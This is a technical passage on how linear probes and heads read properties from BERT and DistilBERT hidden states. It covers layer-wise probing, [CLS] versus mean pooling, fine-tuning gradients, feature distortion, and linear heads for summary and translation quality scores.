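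### What probes find, layer by layer

Training a separate probe on each layer's hidden states shows researchers roughly where information about a property appears and where it fades.

Many of these experiments use SentEval, a collection of sentence tests with 100,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples per task. In *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021) applied it to the average of all BERT-base token states except [CLS]. In *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, Liu and Wu (2026) trained linear probes on [CLS] itself. They used 800 sentences from fiction with four grammatical patterns, including those of "She gave him a book" and "He fought his way to the top".

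| Property | Result by layer | Vector | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | accuracy falls from 0.91 in the first layer to 0.44 in the last | average | Mohebbi and colleagues |
| Tense of the main verb | above 0.82 in every layer | average | Mohebbi and colleagues |
| Singular or plural object | above 0.82 in every layer | average | Mohebbi and colleagues |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | detectable mainly in the upper half | average | Mohebbi and colleagues |
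| Grammatical pattern of the sentence | near chance (25%) in layer 1, above 90% from layer 2 | [CLS] | Liu and Wu |

Surface facts such as length fade in higher layers, while some grammatical facts persist. Detecting a swap requires comparing words with their context, which may be why it takes more layers. In Liu and Wu's data, the four groups of [CLS] vectors are furthest apart at layer 4 and slightly closer together after that.

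High accuracy on the grammatical patterns does not by itself show that the [CLS] vector represents them abstractly, because a probe could score well by detecting particular words. Every sentence of the "fought his way" type contains the word "way", and some verbs, such as "give", are much more common in one pattern than in the others.

Mohebbi and colleagues also examined which tokens their probes relied on. They estimated each token's contribution by multiplying its hidden state by the gradient of the correct label's probability. The probe for swapped words relied most on the swapped words themselves, the tense probe on word endings such as "##ed" and "##s", and the length probe, in the upper layers, on [SEP] and the full stop. The tokenizer uses the same "##s" for plural nouns and for verbs such as "reads", but after the first layers the hidden states for the two uses form separate clusters.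 Much of the information about a sentence is therefore in the hidden states of particular tokens, and it reaches [CLS] only if attention copies it there.

### [CLS] compared with the average

Mean pooling, which represents a text by the average of its token vectors, includes every word's state directly. A linear head on this average gives the same score as applying the head to each token separately and averaging the results:

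w·(Σᵢ hᵢ / n) + b = Σᵢ (w·hᵢ + b) / n

Information from a single word therefore always reaches the score, although its contribution shrinks as the text gets longer. [CLS] can give a decisive word more weight, but only if the attention heads learned to pick it out during pretraining.

Averaging the token vectors (mean pooling) usually works better than using [CLS] when the encoder is frozen. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, trained linear probes on every layer of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a version of BERT whose layers share weights. The three tasks were to detect swapped words, an out-of-place noun or verb, and two clauses in the wrong order. Mean pooling generally beat [CLS] on all three. Mohebbi and colleagues also found that mean pooling matched or beat [CLS] in most layers of BERT.

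The clause-order results also suggest that next-sentence prediction matters for [CLS]. BERT and ALBERT both had a pretraining task about pairs of passages, and their [CLS] states did almost as well as their averages. RoBERTa was pretrained only on masked-word prediction, and its first-token state did much worse than the [CLS] states of the other two. But RoBERTa's average was the best of all, so the information was in the model but had not reached the first token. This fits the fact that masked-word prediction never uses the final [CLS] state. However, the three models also differ in training data and design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the pretraining task.

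DistilBERT falls between these cases because it has no sentence-level task of its own but is trained to match the [CLS] state of BERT, which had one. None of these probing studies tested DistilBERT. Mean pooling is therefore the safer starting point for a frozen DistilBERT. Comparing it with [CLS] takes little extra work because one run of the encoder produces both.

The gap is wider when a program compares two texts without training a probe, often by taking the cosine between their vectors. In *Sentence-BERT* (2019), Reimers and Gurevych found that this cosine was a poor measure of similarity for the [CLS] vectors of an untuned BERT, worse than for averages of older word vectors that ignore context. They then trained BERT to produce sentence vectors whose cosines are a useful measure of similarity.

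A vector can do poorly on this similarity test and still suit a linear head. Suppose two reviews have the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), where the second entry is the verdict. Their cosine is 0.98 because they share the large first entry, yet a linear head with weights (0, 1) separates them. Large entries dominate the cosine, but a trained head can give them zero weight if they don't help. Low scores on similarity tests therefore don't show that untuned [CLS] vectors lack information about quality.

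### Frozen encoders in 2026

Dervishi, Videau and LeCun (2026), in *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders*, tested whether larger encoders have more readable hidden states. They trained modern versions of BERT at several sizes, froze them, averaged the last layer's token states and fitted linear heads by ridge regression. The average GLUE score was 67.4 for a model with 239 million parameters and 64.6 for one with 1.21 billion, although larger models predicted masked words better.

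For the smaller model, the probes scored 84.9% on the tone of film-review sentences but only 59.9% on whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing gets about half right. Probes also scored slightly higher on earlier layers than on the last, with 70.2 three layers before the end of the smaller model and 66.6 at layer 20 of the larger one. Dervishi and colleagues conjecture that the last layers specialise in reconstructing individual tokens, at the expense of more general information. DistilBERT's last layer began as a copy of BERT's last layer, so it may have the same specialisation.

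The researchers' own model, CrossBERT, moves word prediction into a separate small network. The encoder sees only the visible tokens, and the small network uses the encoder's output to guess the hidden ones. The researchers also trained a version of ELECTRA, a model that learns to spot words that another network has replaced. In a further test, they froze each encoder and trained only a small pooling network for tasks from the MTEB collection, such as search, clustering and sentence similarity.

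| Encoder | Parameters | Linear heads, GLUE | Frozen encoder, MTEB |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (modern version) | 239 million | 67.4 | 44.3 |
| CrossBERT | 279 million | 73.8 | 53.7 |
| ELECTRA | 258 million | 76.9 | 26.2 |

The three models are of similar size, so the training task clearly affects how much a linear head can read. ELECTRA's scores also confirm that linear readability and usefulness for comparing texts are separate, since it scores best on one test and by far the worst on the other.

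Boukhari trained two small encoders on Wikipedia, one to predict only masked words and the other to predict the hidden states of missing passages as well. Probes that detected which words a text contained did better on the masked-word model, scoring 75% against 66% on film-review sentences. Linear heads that classified the tone of the same sentences scored about the same on both models (69% and 68%). Masked-word training thus preserved more detail about individual words without making tone noticeably easier to read. Both encoders were trained only briefly and were far weaker than BERT, so the result may not hold for larger models.

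### Does the probe read the property or learn it?

A probe is a trained model, so its accuracy may partly reflect what it learned from the labels. Mohebbi and colleagues note that several researchers have therefore proposed other ways to evaluate probes. This problem is greatest for probes with hidden layers, which can compute nonlinear combinations of the vector's entries. A linear probe cannot, and Cover's theorem implies that it has far too few weights to memorise arbitrary labels for 100,000 training sentences. But it can still learn a shortcut, such as a list of words that often occur with each label.

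Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks as a check. In a control task, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Cat" might always have label 3 and "run" label 1. Because the labels are unrelated to language, a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe gets 95% on the real task and 93% on the control, its success is weak evidence about the encoder. If it gets 60% on the control, memorisation is a much less plausible explanation for the real result.

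Control tasks of this kind concern single words, but a similar task would work for sentences. Liu and Wu did not run a control task, but they could have randomly assigned each verb to one of four groups and labelled every sentence by its verb's group. If a probe on [CLS] could predict these groups almost as well as the grammatical patterns, it might be recognising verbs in both cases.

Voita and Titov (2020) instead measured the description length, which is the number of bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. One way to compute it is to send the labels in blocks. A probe trained on the earlier blocks predicts the next one, and each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave that label.

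Suppose there are 1,000 labels, half of them positive. Without the vectors, each label takes one bit to encode, for a total of 1,000 bits. If a probe guesses at random for the first 100 labels, gives the correct label a probability of 0.7 for the next 100, and 0.95 for the remaining 800, the total is about 211 bits. If another probe guesses at random for the first 500 labels and then reaches 0.95, the total is about 537 bits. Both probes reach the same final accuracy, but the property was much easier to extract in the first case. Description length therefore reflects both the final accuracy and the effort needed to find the property.

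Neither check can show that BERT or DistilBERT itself uses the property. A probe may find a direction that the encoder's later computations, or a head for another task, don't use.

### Why word prediction can make classes linearly readable

BERT never sees labels such as "location" or "favourable" during pretraining, so it is not obvious why a weighted sum of its hidden states should predict them. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, offers a mathematical explanation. It starts from the form of the prediction head. Let z be the vector at the position of a hidden word and Eᵥ the embedding of word v. The model's probability for v is

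p(v) = exp(Eᵥ·z) / Σᵤ exp(Eᵤ·z)

so the log of the ratio between the probabilities of two words v and u is

ln [p(v) / p(u)] = (Eᵥ − Eᵤ)·z

This reads z along one direction. In "The film was [MASK]", for example, the difference between the model's scores for "great" and "awful" is already a linear function of the vector at [MASK].

To get from single words to a class, Wang first proves that if the model predicts words accurately, words that occur in similar contexts must have embeddings that are close together. The guarantee is weaker for rare words, because errors on them barely affect the average loss. Wang then treats the evidence for a class as the total probability of the words that favour it, weighted by how strongly each word favours it. For instance, the context in "traveled to Jordan" makes many place names likely at the last position, which is evidence for the class "location".

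If the words that favour a class have nearly the same embedding, they contribute along nearly the same direction. For example, let z = (1.5, 0.5), and let two equally weighted words have the embeddings (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). The log of their combined evidence, before dividing by the total over all words, is ln(e^1.6 + e^1.4), or 2.198. Replacing both embeddings with their average, (1, 0), gives 1.5 + ln 2, or 2.193, and this expression is linear in z. If the embeddings are instead (1, 2) and (1, −2), the linear formula still gives 2.193, but the true value is 2.627. Dividing by the total doesn't affect which class is chosen, because it changes every class's score by the same amount.

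The result is an upper limit on how much worse a linear probe does than the best possible classifier with the same context. The limit depends on four sources of error:

- the model's errors in predicting words
- the spread of the embeddings within each class
- the mismatch between the word evidence and the real labels
- the limited number of labelled examples

More labels reduce only the last of these. The proof also assumes that every word is reasonably frequent, that few contexts favour two classes almost equally, and that words favouring the same class occur in similar contexts. The third assumption can fail for judgements of quality. "Great" and "awful" fit many of the same sentences, so context alone may not keep their embeddings far apart.

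Wang tested the theory in a simulation with 48 artificial words in 16 groups of synonyms, using a small transformer with 16-dimensional vectors. The distances between the groups' embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the differences between their contexts, although the model was never shown the groups. Linear probes also improved with more labels, as the theory predicts. These results support the proposed mechanism where its conditions largely hold by design, but they are not evidence about English text.

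Wang's theorem does not directly cover the [CLS] vector. It concerns the vector a model uses to predict a word, and a label for that word. BERT predicts no word at [CLS], and a quality score applies to a whole text. DistilBERT's prediction head also has an extra nonlinear layer before the dot products with the embeddings, so the exact linear relation holds for that layer's output, not for the final hidden state. [CLS] may still pick up readable properties from the other tokens through attention, but the theorem does not guarantee it. An earlier result by Saunshi and colleagues (2021), which Wang describes, comes closer to covering whole texts. It shows that next-word prediction can help with a classification task if the task can be written as completing a sentence. For example, a review could be followed by "Overall, the film was".

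Even where the theory applies, it does not give individual entries of z a meaning. Wang points out that multiplying every vector z by an invertible matrix A, and every embedding by the inverse of A's transpose, leaves all the predictions unchanged. For example, one could double entry 1 of every z and halve entry 1 of every embedding, or rotate all the vectors and embeddings together. A linear probe could adapt its weights and give the same scores. Accurate word prediction can therefore make a property readable along some direction without determining which entries that direction involves. DistilBERT's copied layers and cosine loss tie its entries to BERT's, but BERT's prediction task alone did not require that arrangement.

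## How fine-tuning reshapes the vector for the head

Fine-tuning trains the encoder and the head together on labelled texts. The vectors therefore change to suit the head, whereas with a frozen encoder they stay fixed and training can only find the most useful direction among them.

### The gradient on the [CLS] vector

Take a linear head with one output, so that the score is s = w·h + b, the probability is p = σ(s) and the label y is 1 or 0. The cross-entropy loss is

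L = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

Its derivative with respect to the score is p − y, because the slope of the sigmoid, p(1 − p), cancels the denominators. The vector h affects the loss only through the score, and raising entry i of h by a small amount raises the score by wᵢ times that amount. The gradient on the [CLS] vector is therefore

∂L/∂h = (p − y) w

Gradient descent goes against the gradient, so if h could change freely, one step would be

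h ← h + η (y − p) w

Fine-tuning moves h in the direction of w if the text is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. In the earlier four-number example, h is (1.0, −0.5, 2.0, 0.3), w is (0.4, −0.6, 0.1, 1.0) and the probability is 0.67. If the text is positive and η is 0.1, h moves to about (1.013, −0.520, 2.003, 0.333) and the score rises from 0.7 to 0.75. The third entry of h changes least because its weight is closest to zero. When the head's weights were updated instead, the third weight changed most because the third entry of h is the largest. Each step of fine-tuning changes both h and the head's weights.

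The error y − p sets the size of the step. It is 0.5 for a positive text with a score of 0, but only 0.0002 for "I love ice cream", which has a probability of 0.9998. Training therefore mostly moves the vectors of texts that the head still misclassifies or scores near the boundary.

For a rating with squared error, the gradient with respect to the vector is 2(s − y)w, so training moves a text's vector along w only until its score s matches the rating y. With several classes, the gradient is Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) wₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A gradient descent step moves the vector towards the correct class's weights and away from the weights of classes that wrongly received a high probability.

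### From one vector to the whole encoder

The program cannot move a vector directly. It can only change the encoder's weights, which all texts share, so a change that helps one text also moves the others. Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, derived the resulting movement. For N training texts, a small step and a linear head with one output, the vector of text j changes by about

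Δhⱼ = (η/N) Σₙ Kⱼₙ w (yₙ − pₙ)

Kⱼₙ is a 768 × 768 matrix that measures how a change made for text n carries over to text j. Terms from other texts can push text j's score the wrong way, but its own term cannot, because w·Kⱼⱼw is never negative. If a sarcastic review closely resembles many sincere ones, their combined effect can outweigh its own.

If the encoder were a single linear map, Kⱼₙ would be the dot product of the two inputs times the identity matrix. Each text's vector could move only along w, the vectors of similar texts would move together, and the vector of a text whose input was orthogonal to every training input would not move. DistilBERT is nonlinear, and layer normalisation confines its vectors to a curved surface, so they move only roughly along w.

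Even so, the loss depends only on positions along w, so to lower it the encoder must turn whatever distinguishes the classes into a difference along w. In the irony example, fine-tuning pushes sincere praise and ironic complaints one way along w, and ironic praise and sincere complaints the other way. This works only if the encoder learns to compute the combination of praise and irony.

### The effect of DistilBERT's ReLU layer

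DistilBERT's standard head has a ReLU layer before the final weighted sum, so the gradient becomes

∂L/∂h = (p − y) w(h)

Here w(h) is the head's effective weight vector, which depends on which entries of u are positive. Ren and colleagues note that with a linear head the direction of the step is the same for all texts, while with a nonlinear head it depends on the text. During training, dropout also changes w(h) from one training step to the next because it removes random entries of u.

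In the small XOR network, for example, the score is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 0.8 at both (0.4, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.6). The effective weights are (1, 1) at the first point and (−1, −1) at the second. If both texts are favourable, fine-tuning moves the first point up and to the right and the second down and to the left, until they meet near the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. It moves unfavourable texts away from this line on both sides. The classes end up in three bands, with the favourable texts in the middle, so no single flat boundary can separate them.

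With this head, fine-tuning therefore pushes the classes towards linear separability in u, the input of the last layer. The gradient on u is (p − y) times the last layer's weights, so it lies along the same line for every text. The classes may also become linearly separable in the [CLS] vector, but the standard head doesn't require it.

### How far each class gathers into a cluster

Experiments on BERT confirm that fine-tuning simplifies the arrangement of the classes. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) used an algorithm that sorts labelled vectors into clusters. Each cluster contains only one label, and the regions spanned by the clusters do not overlap. If there are as many clusters as labels, a linear classifier can separate the training texts by label.

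On TREC-50, a collection of questions with 50 labels, fine-tuning BERT-base reduced the number of clusters of [CLS] vectors from 162 to 51, and the accuracy of small two-layer probes rose from 85.2% to 90.4%. In a tiny BERT with two layers, the clusters fell from 399 to 51 and probe accuracy rose from 68.1% to 84.0%. Full linear separability would require exactly one cluster per label, so both models ended with one cluster too many.

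Where BERT-base already separated the labels, as in several word-level tasks, fine-tuning pushed the clusters further apart. The earlier paper *DirectProbe* (2021) also found that the smallest distance between clusters increased. The clusters moved by different amounts and in different directions but largely kept their relative positions, so fine-tuning adjusted BERT's existing arrangement more than it replaced it.

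An extreme form of this clustering is neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described in image classifiers. It appears when training continues after the network already classifies almost every training example correctly. It has four parts:

- The vectors of each class contract towards the class mean.
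- The class means become equally far from the overall mean and spread out at the widest possible equal angles.
- Each class's weight vector lines up with its class mean.
- The classifier's choice comes to match the class with the nearest mean.

With two classes, the result would be two points on opposite sides of the overall mean, with w along the line between them.

Movement along w separates the classes, but it doesn't explain why differences parallel to the boundary would disappear. Layer normalisation may be one reason in DistilBERT. With a linear head, the score is a weighted sum of the entries of x̂ plus a constant. These entries have a fixed sum and a fixed sum of squares, so exactly one x̂ gives the highest possible score, and its negative gives the lowest. If training pushed every text to the extreme for its class, each class would shrink to one point, but in practice the training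 steps become tiny long before that.

There is little evidence on collapse in text encoders, and most of it is negative. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) measured collapse during fine-tuning of BERT-base on two datasets, CivilComments (detecting toxic comments) and MultiNLI (deciding how two sentences are logically related). Their measure compares the spread within classes with the spread between class means and approaches zero under collapse. It fell in the first few epochs (passes through the training data), then stayed roughly constant, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps.

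This result does not rule out collapse in the [CLS] vector. The features that Hill and colleagues measured had 168,960 numbers for CivilComments and 98,304 for MultiNLI, which are 220 and 128 times the 768 numbers in one token's state. The features therefore appear to include the states of all tokens, while the head's gradient acts directly only on [CLS].

Collapse on training texts would also be weak evidence of collapse on new ones. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui and colleagues (2022) found collapse on training data in many settings but not on test data. Zhou and Srikumar saw a milder form of this difference. After fine-tuning, the distances between clusters in the training set matched those in the test set less well. The correlation between the two sets of distances fell most, from 0.82 to 0.44, for a small BERT on a task about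 the meaning of prepositions. That was also the only case where fine-tuning lowered accuracy, from 86.3% to 85.1%.

### How much accuracy fine-tuning adds

*Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (Uddin, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) compared frozen and fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa-large, an encoder with 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions. The basic linear probe used either the last layer's first-token state or the average of all its token states, whichever did better on a validation set, so it slightly overestimates how well a probe on the first token alone would do.

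Another experiment tested whether a better way of reading the frozen encoder could replace fine-tuning. One linear probe used 192 views of each text. These were the states at a masked word in 16 versions of a short added phrase, such as "It was [MASK]", from each of the top 12 layers. A more elaborate method combined several kinds of closed-form head, whose weights are calculated directly, as in ridge regression, and also used the model's own predictions for the masked word.

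| Average accuracy (%) | Labels | Last-layer linear probe | Linear probe on 192 views | Closed-form heads | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 development datasets | 512 | 87.21 | 92.46 | 93.77 | 93.22 |
| 11 development datasets | 8,192 | 91.32 | 94.07 | 94.99 | 94.65 |
| SST-2 alone | 8,192 | 87.88 | 94.00 | 95.11 | 94.15 |
| 6 held-out datasets | 512 | 63.00 | 67.37 | 70.74 | 70.21 |
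| 6 held-out datasets | 8,192 | 69.52 | 72.22 | 73.89 | 74.28 |

On the development datasets, fine-tuning beat the last-layer probe by 10.5 points with 64 labels, 6.0 with 512, and 3.3 with 8,192. The probe with 192 views closed more than four fifths of the gap at both 512 and 8,192 labels. Much of what fine-tuning seems to add was therefore already in the frozen encoder, but a linear head could not read it from the last layer's output for the plain text.

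Uddin and colleagues designed the closed-form method while seeing results on the 11 development datasets, so those results favour it somewhat. On the six held-out datasets, the probe with 192 views remained 1.5 to 2.8 points behind fine-tuning or a variant of it that uses less compute. The closed-form method stayed within about half a point of full fine-tuning on average, but the gap was larger on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. With all of CoLA's training sentences, the closed-form method scored 82.7% and full fine-tuning 85.1%.

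Prompt-based fine-tuning, which trains the whole encoder to predict a suitable word at the mask, was the most accurate method on the held-out datasets. With 8,192 labels, it averaged 75.19%, 1.3 points more than the closed-form heads. Uddin and colleagues suggest that this remaining gap reflects real changes to the encoder's representation, though they did not test this directly.

The closed-form method may suit DistilBERT less well. With BERT-large, it scored 1.7 points below the best fine-tuned model on SST-2, apparently because BERT's hidden states at a mask token are less informative than RoBERTa's. DistilBERT was distilled from BERT, so it may share this weakness. The method also runs the encoder 17 times per text, which would cancel DistilBERT's speed advantage.

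Sanh and colleagues report that fine-tuned DistilBERT scores 91.3% on SST-2 and 92.82% on IMDb, which contains full-length film reviews. They give no results for a frozen DistilBERT, so we can't tell from their paper how much fine-tuning added. The closest comparison for the [CLS] vector is BERT-base's gain of 5.1 points from fine-tuning on TREC-50. On SST-2, the frozen BERT with 239 million parameters that Dervishi and colleagues trained reached 84.9% with mean pooling, 6.4 points below the much smaller fine-tuned DistilBERT. Both comparisons suggest that fine-tuning adds several points, but neither measures the gain for DistilBERT directly.

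### What becomes harder to read

The loss depends only on the head's predictions, so it has no term that preserves other information in the vector. Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on CoLA or SST-2, then froze it and trained linear probes on its [CLS] states. The table gives the average change in probe accuracy over the top six layers, in percentage points.

| What the probe detects | After CoLA | After SST-2 |
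|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring words swapped | +4.73 | −4.63 |
| Two clauses in the wrong order | +1.90 | −1.15 |
| An out-of-place noun or verb | +0.26 | −1.28 |

Word order matters more for grammar than for judging the tone of a review, so training on CoLA plausibly makes word order easier to read. In the lower layers, almost all the changes were about one point or less.

At least part of the gain after fine-tuning on CoLA may come from [CLS] collecting information that other tokens already held, rather than from BERT learning more about word order. With mean pooling the gain was only 1.45 points, and [CLS] after fine-tuning rarely did better than the average of the untuned token states. Mosbach and colleagues also found that when they fine-tuned RoBERTa on CoLA through the first token, that token spread its attention over more of the sentence in the last three layers.

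A loss in probing accuracy is just as hard to interpret, because the information may be gone or may still be there in a form that a linear probe can't extract. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged ten image classes into five pairs and trained a network until the vectors of each pair seemed to have collapsed to a single point. Clustering the small remaining differences still recovered the original ten classes. A [CLS] vector fine-tuned for tone may likewise retain traces of the topic, although this experiment did not involve text.

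Sometimes the vector contains the right information but the head uses it badly. In CivilComments, mentions of identity groups are correlated with toxicity, so a classifier can learn to treat a mention as evidence of toxicity. Hill and colleagues kept the fine-tuned BERT fixed and trained only a new last layer. Accuracy on the worst-classified group of comments improved when the new training data was better balanced, but not when the balance was the same as before.

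### Feature distortion and training the head first

Fine-tuning can also make a classifier worse on texts unlike its training data. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) explained this with a linear encoder, where fine-tuning changes the vectors only of inputs that overlap with the training data. The head adapts to the changed vectors and then makes worse predictions from the unchanged ones.

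For example, suppose x₁ measures praise in the vocabulary of film reviews and x₂ measures praise in the vocabulary of restaurant reviews. The pretrained encoder outputs one number, h = x₁ + x₂, and the correct score is 2h. All the training texts are film reviews, so x₂ is always 0. A linear probe learns a weight of 2, which is also right for restaurant reviews. If fine-tuning starts from a weight of 0 and takes very small steps, it ends with h = 1.60x₁ + x₂ and a weight of 1.25. The score for film reviews is still 2x₁, but the score for restaurant reviews is 1.25x₂ instead of 2x₂.

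The remedy is to train the head on the frozen encoder first, then fine-tune everything. In the example, the weight is already 2 when fine-tuning begins, so the error is zero and the encoder does not change. Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on image classification, using six ordinary test sets and ten shifted ones, such as photographs given to a model trained on sketches.

| Training method | Ordinary test data (%) | Shifted data (%) |
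|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Head first, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

In one of these tests, training the head first made the vectors move about 17 times less than in plain fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning is at a disadvantage only when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. It did better than the linear probe on the two shifted sets that closely copied the original data.

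The evidence that frozen encoders are more robust is weaker for text. Uddin and colleagues trained tone classifiers on one set of reviews and tested them on others. An earlier version of their frozen method averaged 90.2% over six training sets with 512 labels each, while full fine-tuning averaged 91.1%. Reviews of different products may be too similar for serious distortion.

Training the head first seems to help with text. In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato (2024) tested this with RoBERTa-base on 13 classification datasets. The approach changed the vectors less than plain fine-tuning did and gave better results on both ordinary and shifted data.

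They found that a smaller starting error is only part of the reason. Training the head alone also makes its weight vector w much longer. On RTE, the test of whether one sentence follows from another, its length grew from 0.78 to 31. Under the gradient formula, a free step changes the [CLS] vector by η(y − p) times the length of w, but it changes the score by η(y − p) times the square of that length. Raising the score by 1 therefore means moving the [CLS] vector by 1 divided by the length of w. For a one-output head, that is about 1.3 when the length is 0.78 but only 0.03 when it is 31.

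Large weights can also make the probabilities too extreme. On RTE, the largest gap between predicted and actual probabilities was 64 percentage points with the head trained first and 53 with plain fine-tuning. Tomihari and Sato reduced these gaps to 14 and 26 points by dividing the scores by a constant chosen on validation data, which leaves the predicted classes unchanged.

Ren and colleagues advise against always training the head to completion. If the head fits the training texts almost perfectly, the errors y − p are close to zero and the encoder hardly adapts, which hurts when the pretrained vectors do not suit the task well. In one of their image experiments, stopping the head's training early gave better final accuracy than skipping it or completing it. They recommend trying several stopping points and choosing among them by validation accuracy.

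## How a weighted sum can express a judgement of quality

The encoder's nonlinear layers compute properties such as whether a text is clear, accurate or well organised, and the linear head only sets how much each one counts towards the score. The nonlinear layers are needed because these properties depend on how words combine, which a weighted sum of the words themselves could not capture.

### Quality as a sum of merits

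Suppose a rater judges explanations by their clarity c and their evidence e, and the ratings come close to

Q = 2c + 3e

Suppose also that both merits are linearly readable from the [CLS] vector, clarity as c = u·h and evidence as e = v·h. Then

Q = 2(u·h) + 3(v·h) = (2u + 3v)·h

so the overall rating is a reading along the single direction w = 2u + 3v. With two entries in place of 768, let u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), which makes w = (3.8, 2.4). A text with the vector (1, 0.5) has a clarity of 1 and an evidence of 1, and both the rater's formula and w·h give it a 5.

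A head can learn w from overall ratings, without labels for clarity or evidence. But the score alone does not show how much each quality contributed. A text with a clarity of 3 and no evidence gets a 6, and so does a text with an evidence of 2 and no clarity. A head for a second rater who cares more about clarity could use the same encoder with a different w.

Many ratings are close to a sum because raters are told to add up separate marks, as examiners do for content, structure and language. For a ranking, the ratings don't have to rise in equal steps with Q. Even if raters bunch the good texts together near the top of the scale, sorting the texts by w·h still puts them in the right order.

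The sum fails when the effect of one merit depends on another. Imagine a rater who considers a fluent falsehood worse than a clumsy one, because it misleads more readers:

| Accurate? | Fluent? | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 4 |
| yes | no | 3 |
| no | no | 2 |
| no | yes | 1 |

A linear head has only one weight for fluency. A positive weight ranks the fluent falsehood above the clumsy one, and a negative weight ranks the clumsy accurate text above the fluent one, so neither fits all four ratings. Exclusive-or poses the same conflict. But if the encoder already computes a third property, which is 1 only for texts that are both accurate and fluent, then weights of 1 for accuracy, −1 for fluency and 2 for the combination, with a constant of 2, give all four ratings exactly. A frozen encoder that lacks this property can't gain it, but fine-tuning can train an encoder to compute it.

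Some failures of a weighted sum are harder to notice. Suppose a text earns 1 point if it is both accurate and clear, and 0 otherwise. If the four kinds of text are equally common, the linear formula with the smallest squared error is −0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5c, where a is 1 for an accurate text, c is 1 for a clear text, and each is 0 otherwise. The formula gives the accurate, clear text 0.75 and correctly ranks it first. But it gives an inaccurate text 0.25 if it is clear and −0.25 if it is unclear, although both earned 0 points. A test that only checks whether the best texts rank first would miss this error.

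### Ratings of summaries and translations

Xenouleas, Malakasiotis and colleagues (2019) ran an early test of such a head on quality ratings in *SUM-QE*. Their model passes a machine-written summary through BERT and computes each quality score as a weighted sum of the resulting vector's entries, plus a constant. They fine-tuned BERT together with the head, training on data from two yearly contests and testing on a third. In each contest, 32 or 35 systems wrote 250-word summaries of news articles, and people rated five qualities of each summary from 1 to 5.

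The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the predicted and human scores. The correlation is 1 if both sets of scores rank the systems in the same order and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

| Quality | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| No needless repetition | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Clear references (who "she" is, for example) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
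| Focus | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Structure and coherence | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

Most of these correlations are high, but they compare each system's average score over 45 or 50 summaries. Errors on single summaries can cancel out in such averages, so the head is probably less reliable for a single text. The result for repetition in 2005 was the weakest because human scores for that quality were all between 4 and 5, which left little difference for the model to predict.

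These results come from five separately fine-tuned copies of BERT, one for each quality. Xenouleas and colleagues also trained a single BERT with five weight vectors, and it did about equally well. One [CLS] vector can therefore support several judgements, each along its own direction. Small differences between versions mean little here, since two mathematically equivalent forms of the shared model scored 0.89 and 0.82 for focus on the 2007 data. They differed only in how the program combined the five losses.

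Xenouleas and colleagues also tested BERT without fine-tuning, using its original next-sentence prediction to estimate how well each sentence of a summary follows the one before. These estimates had correlations of only 0.17 to 0.55 with human scores for references, focus and structure. This baseline used the existing next-sentence head, so it doesn't show what a newly trained linear head could have read from the frozen vector.

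*BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) is the case closest to a linear head on DistilBERT, as it puts a single linear layer directly on BERT's [CLS] vector. BERT receives a reference sentence and a candidate, such as a human translation and a machine translation of the same text, and the head predicts people's ratings of the candidate's quality. Training adjusts both the head and BERT to minimise the squared error.

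For the 2017 edition of an annual translation contest, there were 5,360 rated training examples. The version of the model built on BERT-base reached an average Kendall's tau of 0.57 on the test set, compared with 0.32 for BLEU, an older measure that counts shared word sequences. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ties aside, a tau of 0.57 means the model agreed with the raters on about 78% of pairs.

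Adding a training stage before the one on human ratings raised the tau to 0.61. Sellam and colleagues made 6.5 million altered versions of Wikipedia sentences by replacing words, dropping words, or translating the sentence into another language and back. They then trained BERT to predict nine signals about each original sentence and its altered version, including word overlap and whether one follows logically from the other. Each signal had its own linear layer on the [CLS] vector. This made several aspects of quality linearly readable before the final head was trained to weigh them, which fits the idea of quality as a sum. But the gain may simply come from training on millions of sentence pairs.

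A weighting that suits one set of texts may not suit another. Sellam and colleagues point out that text generators keep improving, so a model trained on ratings from 2015 may fail to distinguish between the best systems of 2019. The faults that separated good texts from bad ones in 2015 may be rare in the newer systems' output.

### Filters for web text

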